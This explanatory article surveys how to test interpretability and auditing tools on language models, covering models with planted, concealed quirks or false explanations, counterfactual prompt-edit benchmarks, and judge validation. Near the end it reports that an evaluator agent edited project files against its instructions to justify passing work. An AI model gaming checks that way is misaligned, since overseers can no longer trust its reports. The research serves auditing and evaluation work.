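The investigator, an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, can chat with the model and use one additional tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it names ten possible behaviours, and a language model checks whether any of them matches the planted one. Ten guesses is generous, but the limit is the same for every tool. Sheshadri and colleagues ran the agent 16 times for each pair of model and tool.

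With chat alone, the agent found the behaviour in 35.5% of runs. The best tool raised this to 58.0% without reading the model's internals. With this tool, a second language model writes many text openings, and the tested model continues them. Tools that use the internals were less successful, and their effect depended on how the tested model was trained. On models trained with documents and the weaker concealment method, five such tools raised success from 40.2% to 46.9% on average. On models trained with KTO, they lowered it by 3 to 4 percentage points. Sparse autoencoders helped little overall, despite some successes. On one model that was sceptical of AI regulation, they raised the agent's success from 1 of 16 runs to 8, but the text-continuation tool raised it to 15.

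The key lists exactly what Sheshadri and colleagues taught the model, but it omits the quirks that Llama already had, so an agent could discover a real quirk and get no credit. It also doesn't identify the features or layers that produce the behaviour, so an analyst can use it to test whether a tool helps to uncover a secret, but not whether the tool has found the right components.

### How the training changes the result

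AuditBench suggests that planting behaviours in only one way isn't enough. Averaged over tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest type of model (documents with the weaker concealment method) and 22.2% on the hardest (transcripts with KTO). But the models also differed in how strongly they showed their behaviours, which could explain some of the gap.

Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, controlled for this. They planted three harmless quirks in small models with about a billion parameters: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, and a habit of mentioning submarines when discussing the military. For each quirk, they used seven training methods and adjusted the training until nearly all the versions showed the quirk at similar rates. They then tried four tools on the models, including an activation oracle,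 which is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations.

The scores still varied widely. In one of the seven methods, the researchers built the quirk into the model's original preference training, which teaches a model from pairs of better and worse responses, instead of adding the quirk afterwards. This is closer to how a quirk might arise by accident, and it was the hardest or second hardest version for activation oracles and steering in every case.

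Distillation made the quirks even harder to find. Szablewski and colleagues trained a clean model of a different type on the quirky model's replies. Activation oracles identified the quirk 41.1% of the time in the original models and 16.3% of the time in the distilled ones. The researchers suggest that the original training text leaves a stylistic trace that distillation removes.

Many researchers mix unrelated text into the training data to make the quirk harder to detect, but this remedy proved unreliable. In eight comparisons using activation oracles, mixing lowered accuracy substantially in two, raised it substantially in two and made little difference in four. Changing the order of the training data mattered much less than changing the method, so random variation in training is unlikely to explain the main result. However, that check covered only the cake quirk, which was hard to detect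 with the tools in any version.

*How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) re-examined 19 of these models using the logit lens, which converts activations partway through a model directly into predicted words. The models that had kept more of their general knowledge were easier to read with this tool (a rank correlation of 0.76 with scores on MMLU, a broad knowledge test), which complicates the conclusion that more realistic models are harder to interpret. Two of the cake models showed their quirk about 71% of the time, but one repeated itself endlessly in ordinary conversation and the other chatted normally. The logit lens surfaced words related to the quirk more often in the model that chatted normally.

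The two findings are compatible, because "realistic" can mean either that the quirk arose naturally or that the rest of the model still works. Nineteen models are too few to show that lost knowledge caused the lower readability. Wang and colleagues found similar damage in Pando, a set of models with planted decision rules, and much of it disappeared when they retrained the models on preference pairs.

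They also recommend blending a fine-tuned model with its original:

W = (1 − q)W₀ + qW₁

W₀ is the original weights, W₁ the fine-tuned weights, and q a number between 0 and 1. A lower q preserves more of the original model but weakens the planted behaviour, so anyone using this method has to measure both effects.

Fine-tuning and checking several models would usually take too long for a session, but an analyst can download released ones. For a fair test, the models should be trained by different methods, show the planted behaviour at similar rates, and still be able to hold an ordinary conversation. A tool that succeeds only on models trained by one method may have detected the method instead of the behaviour.

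### Behaviour measured in the model itself

An analyst can avoid these problems by measuring what the model in the session already does. An answer key for a feature label is the simplest to build, since checking whether a feature fires involves no sampling. A key for the causes of a behaviour takes more work, because the same prompt can produce different responses.

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, automated this with a system called CHIVE. It finds odd behaviours in ordinary models and tests what causes them by editing the prompt. It has four steps:

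1. **Sample.** The model answers each of several thousand prompts 30 times. About 91% of the prompts come from WildChat, a collection of real conversations between users and chatbots.
2. **Screen.** Claude Opus 4.6 reads the responses, looking for unexpected behaviour that occurs in at least 30% of them. It writes a yes-or-no question that detects the behaviour in a single response, and this question stays fixed from then on.
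3. **Investigate.** An agent runs about 10 to 15 experiments. In each, it edits the prompt, collects 30 new responses and measures the change in how often the answer to the fixed question is "yes".
4. **Verify.** A judge reads the record and scores how well the experiments support the agent's explanation. Investigations that score below 8 out of 10 are out.

The answer key consists of claims that a particular edit changes the behaviour's frequency by at least 30 percentage points. It excludes the explanation itself, because that may be partly wrong. CHIVE counts a claim as true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15, and drops claims in between. Each investigation supplies up to two true and two false claims. The false ones are hard to dismiss because the agent had considered each of those edits promising enough to try.

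Three filters then remove claims whose cause is vague, whose effect doesn't recur when another agent makes the same edit, or whose edit changed several things at once. For Google's Gemma-3-27B, 1,408 investigations produced 4,433 claims, and 1,294 remained after filtering and balancing true and false claims. The filters favour behaviours with a clear cause, but Karvonen and colleagues report the same main result without them. An investigation cost about $1.90 in model fees, excluding the cost of running the tested model.

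### Why tools that helped with planted behaviours failed here

Karvonen and colleagues used these claims to test three tools that had helped in auditing games, where an investigator looks for a behaviour planted by fine-tuning. The tools were activation oracles, sparse autoencoders, and natural-language autoencoders, which describe an activation in free text. A predictor read a transcript and one claim, then estimated the probability that the claim was true. When given a tool, it could also ask up to five questions about the model's activations. The table shows AUROC for three predictors on the Gemma claims.

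| Evidence | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| With activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| With natural-language autoencoder | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| With sparse autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

No tool improved on the transcript, and two made Gemini considerably worse. The result held for a second tested model, for different numbers of queries, and after an AI agent spent a night trying to improve how the predictor used each tool.

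Karvonen and colleagues offer an explanation. Planting a behaviour through narrow fine-tuning tends to leave something in the activations that is unrelated to the conversation. If a model has a secret word, for example, an investigator can look for a concept that is active but appears nowhere in the prompt. The cause of a natural behaviour is usually in the prompt, so it doesn't stand out. The tools described the edited part of the prompt and the behaviour, but almost never the connection between them. Among 479 true claims, the natural-language autoencoder gave the causal link in three.

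The tools could also mislead the predictor. In one case, Gemma had to look up a streamer's goals on Twitch, a video site, but the user hadn't named a channel. Gemma entered "xqc", a default value it had copied from the description of a different function. The natural-language autoencoder's output repeatedly mentioned famous streamers, and xqc is one, so the predictor concluded that Gemma was choosing a celebrity. It wrongly rejected the claim that changing the default would change Gemma's answer. Without the tool, it had leaned slightly towards accepting the claim.

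The contrast between planted and natural behaviours may be less sharp than described above. On AuditBench, sparse autoencoders gave little benefit even though every behaviour was planted. The tests also differ in that AuditBench's agent can chat with the model and has to work out the hidden behaviour itself, while CHIVE's predictor only judges whether a given claim is true. A fair test of the explanation would give the same predictor the same type of claim about planted and natural behaviours. Until someone runs that test, planting is only a plausible reason for the difference.

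The CHIVE result supports only limited conclusions. It covers only tools that read activations. Karvonen and colleagues excluded steering and activation patching because a predictor that could intervene on the model would come close to running the experiment that produced the answer key. CHIVE is therefore little help in judging interventions. Also, no one knows how high even the best possible predictor could score, since some effects may be impossible to foresee without running the edit.

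The task is also a proxy, because anyone who can sample from the model can run the edit and see what happens without a tool to predict the result. *Evaluating Explanations of LLM Behavior In The Wild with Counterfactual Experiments*, a post about the work, notes that Anthropic tends to use such tools for questions that can't be checked this way, such as whether a model behaved well because it suspected a test. Researchers can't easily settle that question by editing the prompt, because it is hard to write convincing scenarios in which the model could do serious harm. In a comment on the post, a co-author argues that interpretability has the most to offer in such cases, and that the way CHIVE is built favours methods based on inputs and outputs.

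The same co-author still thinks CHIVE is a fair test, since the tools could plausibly have helped, and thinks less of the tools as a result. That seems right. Many of CHIVE's behaviours have simple causes, such as a misleading parameter name, and a tool that adds nothing in those cases needs separate evidence before anyone relies on it for subtler ones. Claims about what a model believed often imply a causal claim too. If an auditor finds that a model "thought its actions were allowed", this is reassuring only if the model would have stopped if it had thought they weren't.

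A reader of the post suggested that some of these behaviours may come from simple correlations in the training data, leaving little reasoning in the activations for a tool to detect. An analyst who suspects this could divide the items into those that seem to require reasoning and those that don't, and check whether the tool does better on the first group.

For the analyst with the health model, a measured key is the most relevant of the four because it covers the model being analysed and behaviour that nobody planted. The analyst still needs a planted key to test whether a tool can reveal something the model hides, since they may not know which prompts to edit.

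### Making a key in the session

One of CHIVE's examples shows how to make a single item. A user gave Gemma a script containing a function called randomNum(max, min), which multiplies a random fraction by max, rounds down and adds min. The call randomNum(10, 2) therefore returns a whole number from 2 to 11, but Gemma usually answered 2 to 9. The parameter name "max" may have caused the error, because it suggests an upper limit.

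To test this, an analyst chooses a yes-or-no question, such as "Does the response treat max as the top of the range?", and answers it for 30 responses to the original prompt. The analyst then renames the two parameters a and b, changes nothing else, and answers the same question for 30 responses to the edited prompt. In CHIVE's data, the mistake occurred in 26 of 30 responses (86.7%) before the edit and 1 of 30 (3.3%) after it, a drop of 83 percentage points.

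The usual standard error for a difference between two rates is

√(p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n)

With p₁ = 0.867, p₂ = 0.033 and n = 30, the standard error of the difference is 0.070, which gives a 95% interval of about 70 to 97 points. This formula is unreliable when a rate is close to 0 or 1. Combining a Wilson interval for each rate works better and gives 62 to 92 points. That whole interval is above CHIVE's 50-point threshold, so the analyst can safely mark the claim as true.

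Labels based on smaller shifts are less certain. Suppose the health model tells a user with a rash to see a doctor in 15 of 30 responses, and in 11 of 30 after the analyst deletes the words "for two days". The drop is 13 points, so CHIVE's rule would label the claim false. But the Wilson-based 95% interval runs from a rise of 11 points to a drop of 36. The edit may well have an effect of more than 30 points, which would make the label wrong. With 100 responses to each version of the prompt and rates of 50% and 37%, the interval would run from a rise of 1 point to a drop of 26, and the analyst could be fairly confident in the label. If computing time is short, extra samples are more useful for the false items than for items like the randomNum one.

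These intervals are also why CHIVE excludes edits with mid-sized measured effects. If an edit truly lowers a behaviour from 65% to 35%, a single cutoff at 30 points would label it almost at random. With the gap, taking 30 samples with the edit and 30 without would put it in the true group about 7% of the time, in the false group about 11% of the time, and otherwise exclude it. As a result, the benchmark contains few edits with moderate effects, so a tool's score is weak evidence of how well it handles them.

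Choosing items by their results also introduces bias. If the analyst picks a behaviour because it was common in the first 30 responses, its true rate is probably somewhat lower. CHIVE uses its screening responses as the baseline, so it is exposed to this bias, though the effect is small compared with a shift of 83 points. An analyst can avoid the bias by drawing 30 fresh responses after choosing the behaviour. The same applies to an edit chosen because it had the largest effect of fifteen. CHIVE repeats its edits before accepting them, and about one claim in ten fails at that stage.

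Several items can share a baseline. Four edits to one prompt need five batches of 30 responses, or 150 in total, so twenty items from five prompts need 750. But items that share a prompt aren't fully independent, so these twenty provide less evidence than twenty items that each come from a different prompt.

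## Writing the items and grading the answers

An accurate answer key doesn't help if the items are so easy that a wrong label passes them all. Suppose the feature labelled "medical doubt" actually responds to hedging on any subject. An analyst who suspects this might compare three labels, "medical doubt", "health" and "hedging". The table gives four passages, each label's prediction, and the activation the analyst might measure.

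| Passage | "Medical doubt" | "Health" | "Hedging" | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The rash may be an allergy, but it's hard to be sure. | Fires | Fires | Fires | 6.1 |
| The Leeds train leaves at 9:40 from platform 2. | Silent | Silent | Silent | 0 |
| Take one tablet every six hours with food. | Silent | Fires | Silent | 0 |
| The lock may be frozen, but it's hard to be sure. | Silent | Silent | Fires | 5.4 |

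The train sentence is an easy negative, and all three labels pass it. In a test with only rash and train sentences, each label would score 100%. "Health" fails on the tablet sentence, and "medical doubt" fails on the lock sentence. Both sentences are hard negatives for "medical doubt", meaning they share words, a topic or a format with the concept but fall outside it. With five passages of each type, "hedging" gets 20 out of 20, "medical doubt" 15 and "health" 10.

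The percentages depend on the mix of passage types. Twenty more train sentences would raise the score for "medical doubt" from 75% to 87.5% without making it a better label, so the analyst should set the mix in advance and report a score for each type.

### Writing items that a wrong label fails

Hard negatives are easiest to write after listing the rival labels, because the useful passages are those for which the labels predict different activations. In an example from *SAEScientist-Bench*, Claude Opus 5 was looking for a cat feature and found a candidate that activated at 32.92 on a sentence about a sleeping cat. It then tried "Copycat killer" (44.00) and "Catalytic converter" (24.54), which showed that the candidate responded to the letters "cat". On the first sentence alone, the candidate would have looked slightly better than the feature experts had chosen, which scored 30.96 there but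 only 1.27 on "Copycat killer" and 0 on "Catalytic converter".

Format can mislead in the same way. Another agent, GLM-5.2, chose a feature for clinical symptoms that had an activation of 70.25 on the history of a married accountant with no symptoms. The feature probably tracked the style of clinical notes. GLM-5.2 wrote this test itself but dismissed the result as negligible.

Neutral texts, which are unrelated to the concept, can catch faults that nobody anticipated. Three agents in the same benchmark chose one particular feature for Portuguese. Its AUROC, calculated from the published activations, is 0.81 against the eight hard negatives but 0.56 against the four neutral texts. An English sentence about a warranty activated it more strongly than five of the eight Portuguese sentences. Four texts are too few to estimate the AUROC precisely, but they are enough to show that something is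 wrong.

A set scored by plain accuracy needs about as many "yes" answers as "no" answers, and the analyst can count them only after measuring the activations. The feature fires on 10 of the 20 passages above, but a feature for medical doubt would have fired on only five.

The analyst also has to decide how strongly a feature must activate to count as firing. In *SAEScientist-Bench*, the experts' features had non-zero activations on 61% of the hard negatives, but they almost always activated more strongly on the positive texts (average AUROC 0.99). An answer key that counted any activation above zero as firing would penalise good labels. Setting a higher threshold in advance is safer, as is asking which of two passages activates the feature more.

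Wording needs to vary too. If every doubtful passage contains "may", the label "the word may" will score as well as "hedging". The analyst can add doubtful passages without the word ("I'd want a second opinion before calling that a sprain") and confident ones that contain it ("Her scan in May confirmed the fracture"). Matched pairs such as the rash and the lock are still useful, because only the subject changes, but each pair should use a different template.

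The items should range from easy ones that any working tool passes to hard ones that only a precise tool passes. Failure on the easy items usually means a bug in the code. The writer can only guess how hard each item is, but the analyst can check the guess by counting how many rival labels pass the item. In the table, all three labels pass the train item, two pass the tablet item and one passes the lock item.

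### A benchmark built from three kinds of text

*SAEScientist-Bench* uses positive, hard-negative and neutral texts throughout. Each of its 20 tasks gives an agent a concept and a layer of the model Gemma-2-9B-IT. The concepts include languages, types of document such as job postings and tax filings, and cats. The agent has to find which of the 131,072 features in that layer's sparse autoencoder best represents the concept. It writes its own texts, sends up to 64 at a time to the autoencoder, reads the activations and submits one feature.

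The researchers then score that feature on eight positive texts, eight hard negatives and four neutral texts per task, none of which the agent has seen. For Portuguese, the hard negatives include a Spanish sentence, an English sentence about Portuguese grammar, and a list of Portuguese words inside an English sentence. The set stays fixed while the agents work, so they can't adjust their choice to it.

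A text's activation is the average of its three highest token activations, which reduces the influence of stray words. One Portuguese feature peaked at 5.56 on a single token of the word list but at only 2.96 in a real Portuguese sentence. Averaging the top three tokens gives 1.85 for the list and 2.60 for the sentence, which correctly ranks the sentence higher.

Each feature gets three scores:

Rank = 100 × 2r_E / (r_f + r_E)

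Selectivity = 100 × max(0, 2 AUROC − 1)

Steering = 100 × max(0, (T_f − max(T_base, T_random)) / 4)

Here r_f is the submitted feature's average position when all features are sorted by activation on the positive texts, and r_E is the average position of the feature experts chose. AUROC compares the positive texts with the twelve others. For steering, Gemma answers 20 prompts that don't mention the concept, and a judge rates how strongly the concept appears in each answer from 0 to 4. T_f is the average rating with steering, T_base is the average without it, and T_random is the average when steering with a random direction instead of the feature's.

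GPT-5.6 Sol's Portuguese feature shows how the scores can conflict. Its average position was 642.6, against 13.0 for the experts' feature, so its rank score was 26/655.6 × 100, or 3.97. Its selectivity score was a perfect 100, and its steering score was 88.75, higher than the experts' 85.00. The three scores average 64.24 for Sol and 95.00 for the experts. But position 643 is still in the top 0.5% of the dictionary, and the average would mislead an analyst who only wants to steer the model, because Sol's feature is the better choice for that purpose.

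The random direction has the same length and multiplier as the feature's direction. A large push in any direction can disrupt a model's output, and a judge might see traces of the concept in the result. Subtracting the higher of the two control ratings leaves only the effect specific to the feature. In the 13 tasks for which the researchers break down the ratings, both controls scored zero, so the subtraction changed nothing, but it ruled out an alternative explanation. The control would matter more for hedging, because Gemma hedges in ordinary answers and a random push might make it hedge more.

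The table shows the experts' features and four of the ten agents: the three that ranked first on at least one score and the one with the lowest overall score. Each agent's scores are averages over three runs.

| Source of the features | Rank | Selectivity | Steering | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 100.00 | 98.92 | 57.75 | 85.56 |
| Kimi K3 | 74.30 | 92.91 | 30.26 | 65.82 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 75.35 | 91.89 | 28.99 | 65.41 |
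| Grok 4.6 | 67.21 | 90.11 | 31.47 | 62.93 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 46.92 | 83.36 | 20.54 | 50.27 |

The best agent scores were 92.91 on selectivity and 31.47 on steering, compared with 98.92 and 57.75 for the experts. Agents found features that respond to a concept much more reliably than features that produce it, so testing only whether features fired would have badly overestimated how useful the agents' choices were for steering.

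The selectivity gap may be even smaller than it looks, because the researchers had used the same 20 texts to check the experts' features, which gave those features an advantage. This advantage doesn't explain the steering gap, because steering was tested on separate prompts.

Agents can also choose features that score higher than the experts' features. For real-estate listings, two of the agents' features raised the concept's presence by 90% and 94% of the scale, compared with 39% for the experts' feature. But they made 32.5% and 52.5% of the outputs incoherent, repetitive or otherwise broken. The judge records broken text separately and it doesn't affect the steering score, so anyone copying this design should limit how much broken text a feature can produce.

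### Items drafted by an agent

Agents can also write poor tests. The Portuguese feature that three agents chose did not activate at all on a frozen sentence about children playing in the rain. Claude Opus 5 wrote a good test for Portuguese, using the same passage in three languages. The feature it chose activated more strongly on the English version (4.50) than on the Portuguese one (3.81), but Claude submitted that feature anyway.

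If an analyst asks an agent for forty expressions of medical doubt, the agent may write forty versions of "I'm not sure whether this headache is serious", which are little more useful than one. The agent may also give away the answer by making the positives longer than the negatives or by repeating words from the label. Some items will be ambiguous. For example, if the question is "Does the model recommend a doctor?", it is unclear whether the reply "a pharmacist could take a look" counts.

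*Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) examines nine widely used benchmarks for ambiguous questions, wrong answer keys and grading errors. Its examples include mathematics problems whose answer keys calculate depreciation as linear when it is exponential.

Studies of generated benchmarks suggest that roughly one item in ten is faulty. *BenchBench* (Zheng, Luo and colleagues, 2026) had language models write 16,669 questions on computing, mathematics, medicine and reasoning about other people's minds. Automatic checks removed 11% of the questions, ranging from 3.5% for the most reliable model to 14.1% for the least. Filtering leaves some faults behind. For *AutoCodeBench* (2025), six annotators reviewed programming problems that had already passed a model's quality control, and judged 87.6% valid. The true share of valid problems may be lower, because the annotators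 could see another model's notes on each problem.

Writing questions by hand doesn't solve this. *KVoiceBench, KOpenAudioBench, and KMMAU* (2026), a paper on Korean speech benchmarks, compares ways of writing questions about audio. To pass, a question needed two annotators to agree that it was answerable. Questions written by a language model passed 90.0% of the time and those written by people 89.7%, while questions generated by a fixed rule from data about the speakers always passed.

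*HLE-Verified* (2026) found even more problems in Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very difficult questions. Only 668 passed without changes, 1,143 needed revision and 689 remained uncertain. Verification and revision raised models' scores by 7 to 10 points on average.

Having people check the items seems to help. *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?* (2026), an audit of Icelandic tests, found clearly fewer errors where people had helped to write, translate or check the items. In one machine-translated question about places, the option "Turkey" had been translated as the Icelandic word for the bird.

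For an interpretability tool, the analyst can let the agent write the passages but get the answers by measuring the model. This prevents most errors in the answer key, but not repetition, ambiguity or accidental clues to the answer. To find repetition, the analyst can replace the nouns in each item with a placeholder and count how many different sentences remain. Comparing the length, punctuation and vocabulary of the "yes" and "no" items will reveal many accidental clues.

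A second agent can then answer each item by rerunning the measurement from the item's text, without seeing the stored answer. *FactoryBench* (2026), a benchmark on industrial machines, uses this kind of blind check for repaired questions. Its solver reproduced 19 of the 20 stored answers in the subset that received blind verdicts. For items about prompt edits, CHIVE's filters serve a similar purpose by removing causes that are vague and effects that don't recur.

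Asking a model to find a specific fault in an item, such as a second defensible answer, is more useful than asking it to rate the item from 1 to 5, because the analyst can then confirm the fault. Four models rated the same 200 questions for *SPM-Bench* (2026), a microscopy benchmark, and their averages ranged from 3.86 to 4.71. A rule such as "keep everything above 4" would therefore depend heavily on the choice of model.

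The analyst can usually read every item in a set written during a session, or a random sample if there are several hundred. If a sample of n items has no faults, then with 95% confidence at most about 3/n of the set is faulty, which is 10% for a sample of 30 and 5% for 60. Each type of item needs its own sample, since the Korean results suggest that faults depend on how an item was made. The analyst should also read every item on which two tools disagree, because those items determine the ranking. This should be done without knowing which tool gave which answer, since it is otherwise too easy to find fault only with the items that the preferred tool got wrong.

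### Exact answers before judges

Code can grade whether a feature fires, which option the model picks and how far a probability falls. Zheng and colleagues used exact or numerical matching wherever they could, and needed a judge for only about 22% of responses.

Exact grading can go wrong too. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues, 2026) reports an expert review of 496 runs from four families of tests for agents that call software. The official verdict was wrong in 92 runs (18.5%). Some exact checks rejected agents that had reached a valid result by an unexpected route. A test of circuit-finding tools could make a similar mistake by rejecting "layer 8, head 2" because the answer key lists "8.2".

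One benchmark graded by a judge gave inconsistent scores, ranging from 57.9% to 76.8% when the researchers ran it 23 times with the same setup. They then built a benchmark in which code checks the facts first, and a judge assesses only qualities such as clarity and can't overturn a failed check. By their own count, the new benchmark's verdicts matched the experts' 95.5% of the time. Reviewing each of the original 496 runs took about 11 minutes, so an analyst can't check many long investigations by hand in one session.

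Some free-text answers can be graded as multiple choice. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, GPT-5 reads an agent's explanation of a component and picks the matching description from the published analysis of the circuit. The chance of a lucky match depends on the number of descriptions. Random guessing would be right half the time for one circuit in the study, which has two descriptions, and about 14% of the time for another, which has seven. An analyst who uses this method should report the chance level and add the option "none of these".

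The published description may itself be imprecise. The researchers tested one attention head labeled "previous-token head" on 150 texts and found that it attended most to the previous token in only 42% of cases. An answer giving this percentage would be easier to grade than one describing the head's role.

### Writing a rubric and checking the judge

When a judge is unavoidable, it needs a written rubric that covers the likely disputes. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026), a paper on a method for labelling features, includes prompts for judging labels. The judge first decides whether the marked text in each example fits the label. A second prompt instructs the judge to lower the grade when the examples are mixed, and not to reject a feature just because it concerns punctuation or code. It also warns against vague labels such as "things", "important words" and long comma-separated lists.

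The rubric in *SAEScientist-Bench* specifies what counts as evidence for each concept. For cats, whiskers and purring count, but words like "elegant" and "independent" don't.

The judge shouldn't be told which tool produced an answer. *SAEScientist-Bench*, for example, labels the steered, unsteered and random outputs A, B and C in shuffled order, and its judge rates each set twice. Hiding the names may not be enough, however. The survey *When AIs Judge AIs* (2025) reports that judges can favour a familiar writing style and arguments from a model of their own family. The analyst can reduce this bias by putting all answers into one format and choosing a judge from a different family than the models that wrote them.

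The judge also needs checking against people. Suppose a person and a judge each grade the same 100 answers.

| | Judge accepts | Judge rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Person accepts | 90 | 4 |
| Person rejects | 4 | 2 |

They agree on 92%, which sounds good. But both accept 94% of answers, so they would often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

The observed agreement p_o is 0.92. The agreement expected by chance, p_e, is 0.94² + 0.06², or 0.887. Kappa is therefore 0.29, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The judge accepted four of the six wrong answers.

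A judge this lenient hides differences between tools. If it accepts a share s of the right answers and a share f of the wrong ones, a tool that is right with probability p gets an average score of

sp + f(1 − p)

The measured difference between two tools is (s − f) times the real difference. With s at 90/94 and f at 4/6, s − f is 0.29, so a real advantage of 20 points would appear as about 6. This assumes that s and f are the same for both tools. If the judge accepts more wrong answers from one tool because of their style, the worse tool could score higher.

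Six wrong answers are too few to estimate f well. The analyst can add answers from a deliberately bad tool until about half the sample is wrong, and should grade them before looking at the judge's verdicts. If a second person grades some of the same answers, the analyst can see how much people disagree, which helps interpret the judge's kappa.

*SAEScientist-Bench* leaves human validation of its judge to future work. The lack of validation matters little for Portuguese, where anyone can see whether the output changed language, but it matters more for concepts such as portfolio allocation.

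### Rerunning the work behind a claim

A judge that reads only a report can't tell whether the experiments in it happened as described. In *The Story is Not the Science*, Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) built MechEvalAgent, an agent that also runs the code. They tested it on 30 pieces of interpretability research: ten replications of known results and ten open-ended investigations, all by an AI agent, and ten projects by human researchers.

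MechEvalAgent answers a list of pass-or-fail questions. It compares the plan, the code and the conclusions, then runs the code. A new session repeats the experiment using the plan and code but not the report, so it can't copy the expected result. Another agent checks whether the new numbers are within 5% of the originals. Finally, MechEvalAgent tests whether the finding holds for another model or new data.

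Over 90% of the projects failed at least one question on reproducibility, and 80% failed at least one on coherence. In a replication of the Mary-and-John circuit, the report claimed that the result "strongly supports" the hypothesis, but the circuit's preference for the right name was −4.2% of the full model's, so it slightly preferred the wrong one. In another project, the report gave a correlation of 0.66, but the rerun produced a better one, 0.72. The original code had used only the first 20 examples, which the report didn't mention.

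Three human experts answered the same questions, with one expert assigned to each project. MechEvalAgent's answers matched theirs more than 80% of the time. It caught 67 of the 87 problems they found and reported 51 others. Versions that couldn't run the code, or were given only the report, matched the experts about 45% of the time and gave failing grades to too much of the work.

The agreement figure should be read with the same caution as the 92% above, because most answers were passes. Of the 138 problems that either side reported, both reported only 67, or 49%. MechEvalAgent also had more chances to find problems, because it evaluated each project three times and a fail in any run counted. When Bai and colleagues required at least two fails, agreement rose to 89.4%.

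Some of the 51 extra problems are clearly real, such as the unreported subset. Others may be differences of interpretation, especially over whether repeated code counts as redundant. The experts rated MechEvalAgent's judgements above 4.7 out of 5 on average, but they also co-wrote the paper. Each project had only one expert, so MechEvalAgent's disagreements with the experts can't be compared with the experts' disagreements with each other.

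Running the code also prevented some mistaken criticisms. A human judge criticised one project for switching to a different model without justification, but the code switched only when the first model failed to load. MechEvalAgent missed other problems that a human caught, such as a reported effect of +0.13 that came from a single translation task instead of the average over all tasks.

The evaluator was biased toward passing work. In early runs, it sometimes edited the project's files to justify a pass, against its instructions, so the researchers had to restrict its access. It also occasionally changed code it was supposed to copy exactly.

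An analyst can do a smaller version of this in a session. Suppose an agent claims that a new labelling prompt raised the AUROC from 0.78 to 0.90. Before accepting the claim, the analyst can give the code and items to a fresh agent and ask it to compute both AUROCs without telling it the claimed values. The files should be read-only.

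## Comparing the tool with having no tool

Suppose a language model reads the feature labels for the health model, predicts whether the health model will send each of 100 new users to a doctor, and gets 85 right. Even if the grading is flawless, the score doesn't show that the labels helped, because the predictor can also use the users' questions and some medical knowledge. If it gets 84 right on the same items without the labels, the uplift is only one point.

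Running this no-tool baseline can overturn a result. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) examines tools in which one language model describes another's activations in plain English. Earlier researchers had tested such tools with factual questions. For example, the tool receives the activations from a text that mentions the United States and has to name the country's currency. On Llama 3.1 8B, a tool called LIT averaged 64% over six topics, but so did an ordinary copy of Llama that received the text and no activations. LIT's score therefore doesn't by itself show that it can extract the model's knowledge. On Ministral 8B, LIT averaged 61%, while the model given only the text averaged 68%.

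Li and colleagues also trained a model to reconstruct the text from the activations. Answers based on the reconstructed text were about as accurate as LIT's on most topics. LIT may therefore have been recovering the prompt and answering from general knowledge, in which case an analyst would learn nothing new about the model from its answers.

### A limit on how much a tool can add

A tool can also appear to help when the real cause is better questioning. If an auditor finds a hidden rule with a tool, but the model would have stated the rule when asked, the auditor didn't need the tool. Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Pando*, call this problem the elicitation confounder. They show that the possible uplift depends on what the tool adds to the evidence already available:

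0 ≤ Acc\*(D, V, W) − Acc\*(D, V) ≤ √(½ I(Y; W | D, V, X))

X is a new input and Y is the model's yes-or-no answer to it. D is a set of example inputs with the model's answers, V is the explanation the model gives when asked, and W is the tool's output. Acc\* is the accuracy of the best possible predictor that uses the evidence in brackets, so the middle expression is the uplift. The conditional mutual information I(Y; W | D, V, X) measures how much W reduces uncertainty about Y for someone who already has D, V and X.

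The proof starts from the fact that the best predictor always picks the more likely answer. A tool can improve its accuracy only by changing the probability it assigns to "yes", and the uplift can't exceed the average size of that change. Pinsker's inequality limits that average change in terms of the information gained.

If the examples and the explanation already contain all the information W has about the answer, the information term is zero and so is the uplift. If W adds 0.02 nats (a yes-or-no answer with even odds contains 0.69), the uplift can be at most √0.01, or 10 percentage points.

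The bound applies to ideal predictors, and a real predictor can violate it in either direction. A language model may miss a pattern in the examples until a tool's output points it out, so the output can improve its predictions without adding any information. Useless output can also distract the model and make its predictions worse, whereas an ideal predictor would ignore it.

### How Pando works

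Zhong and colleagues released the Pando benchmark in April 2026 to separate what a tool adds from what one could learn about a model without it. Its models make yes-or-no decisions about whether to buy a car, whether to watch a film, or whether a request violates a policy. Each input has ten fields. For a car, five are numbers, such as price and horsepower, and five have two possible values, such as new or used.

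The researchers generated a random decision tree as the rule for each model. A tree of depth 1 tests one field ("buy the car if it is used"). A tree of depth 4 tests four fields before reaching any answer, and the threshold for one field can depend on the values of others. The researchers then trained Gemma-2-2B on 100,000 examples of the rule, worded in about 1,000 different ways, and kept only models that followed it on more than 95% of new inputs.

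The models also differed in what they learned to say about their decisions. Some learned to give the true reason after each answer. Others learned to give a false reason, taken from a second tree that shared no fields with the real one. The rest learned to answer only "yes" or "no". With three subjects, four depths, three kinds of explanation and 20 models for each combination, there are 720 models.

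To test a tool, Zhong and colleagues take 100 new inputs, half with the answer "yes", and pick ten at random. Their code fixes this choice, so every method gets the same ten examples. GPT-5.1 reads the examples with the model's answers and the tool's output for those ten inputs, then writes a rule. GPT-4.1 applies the rule to the other 90 inputs. The no-tool baseline uses the same two models and instructions but leaves out the tool's output.

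Another baseline asks the model to explain its answer. The software starts the model's reply with that answer and the word "because", lets the model write up to ten more tokens, and gives the result to GPT-5.1.

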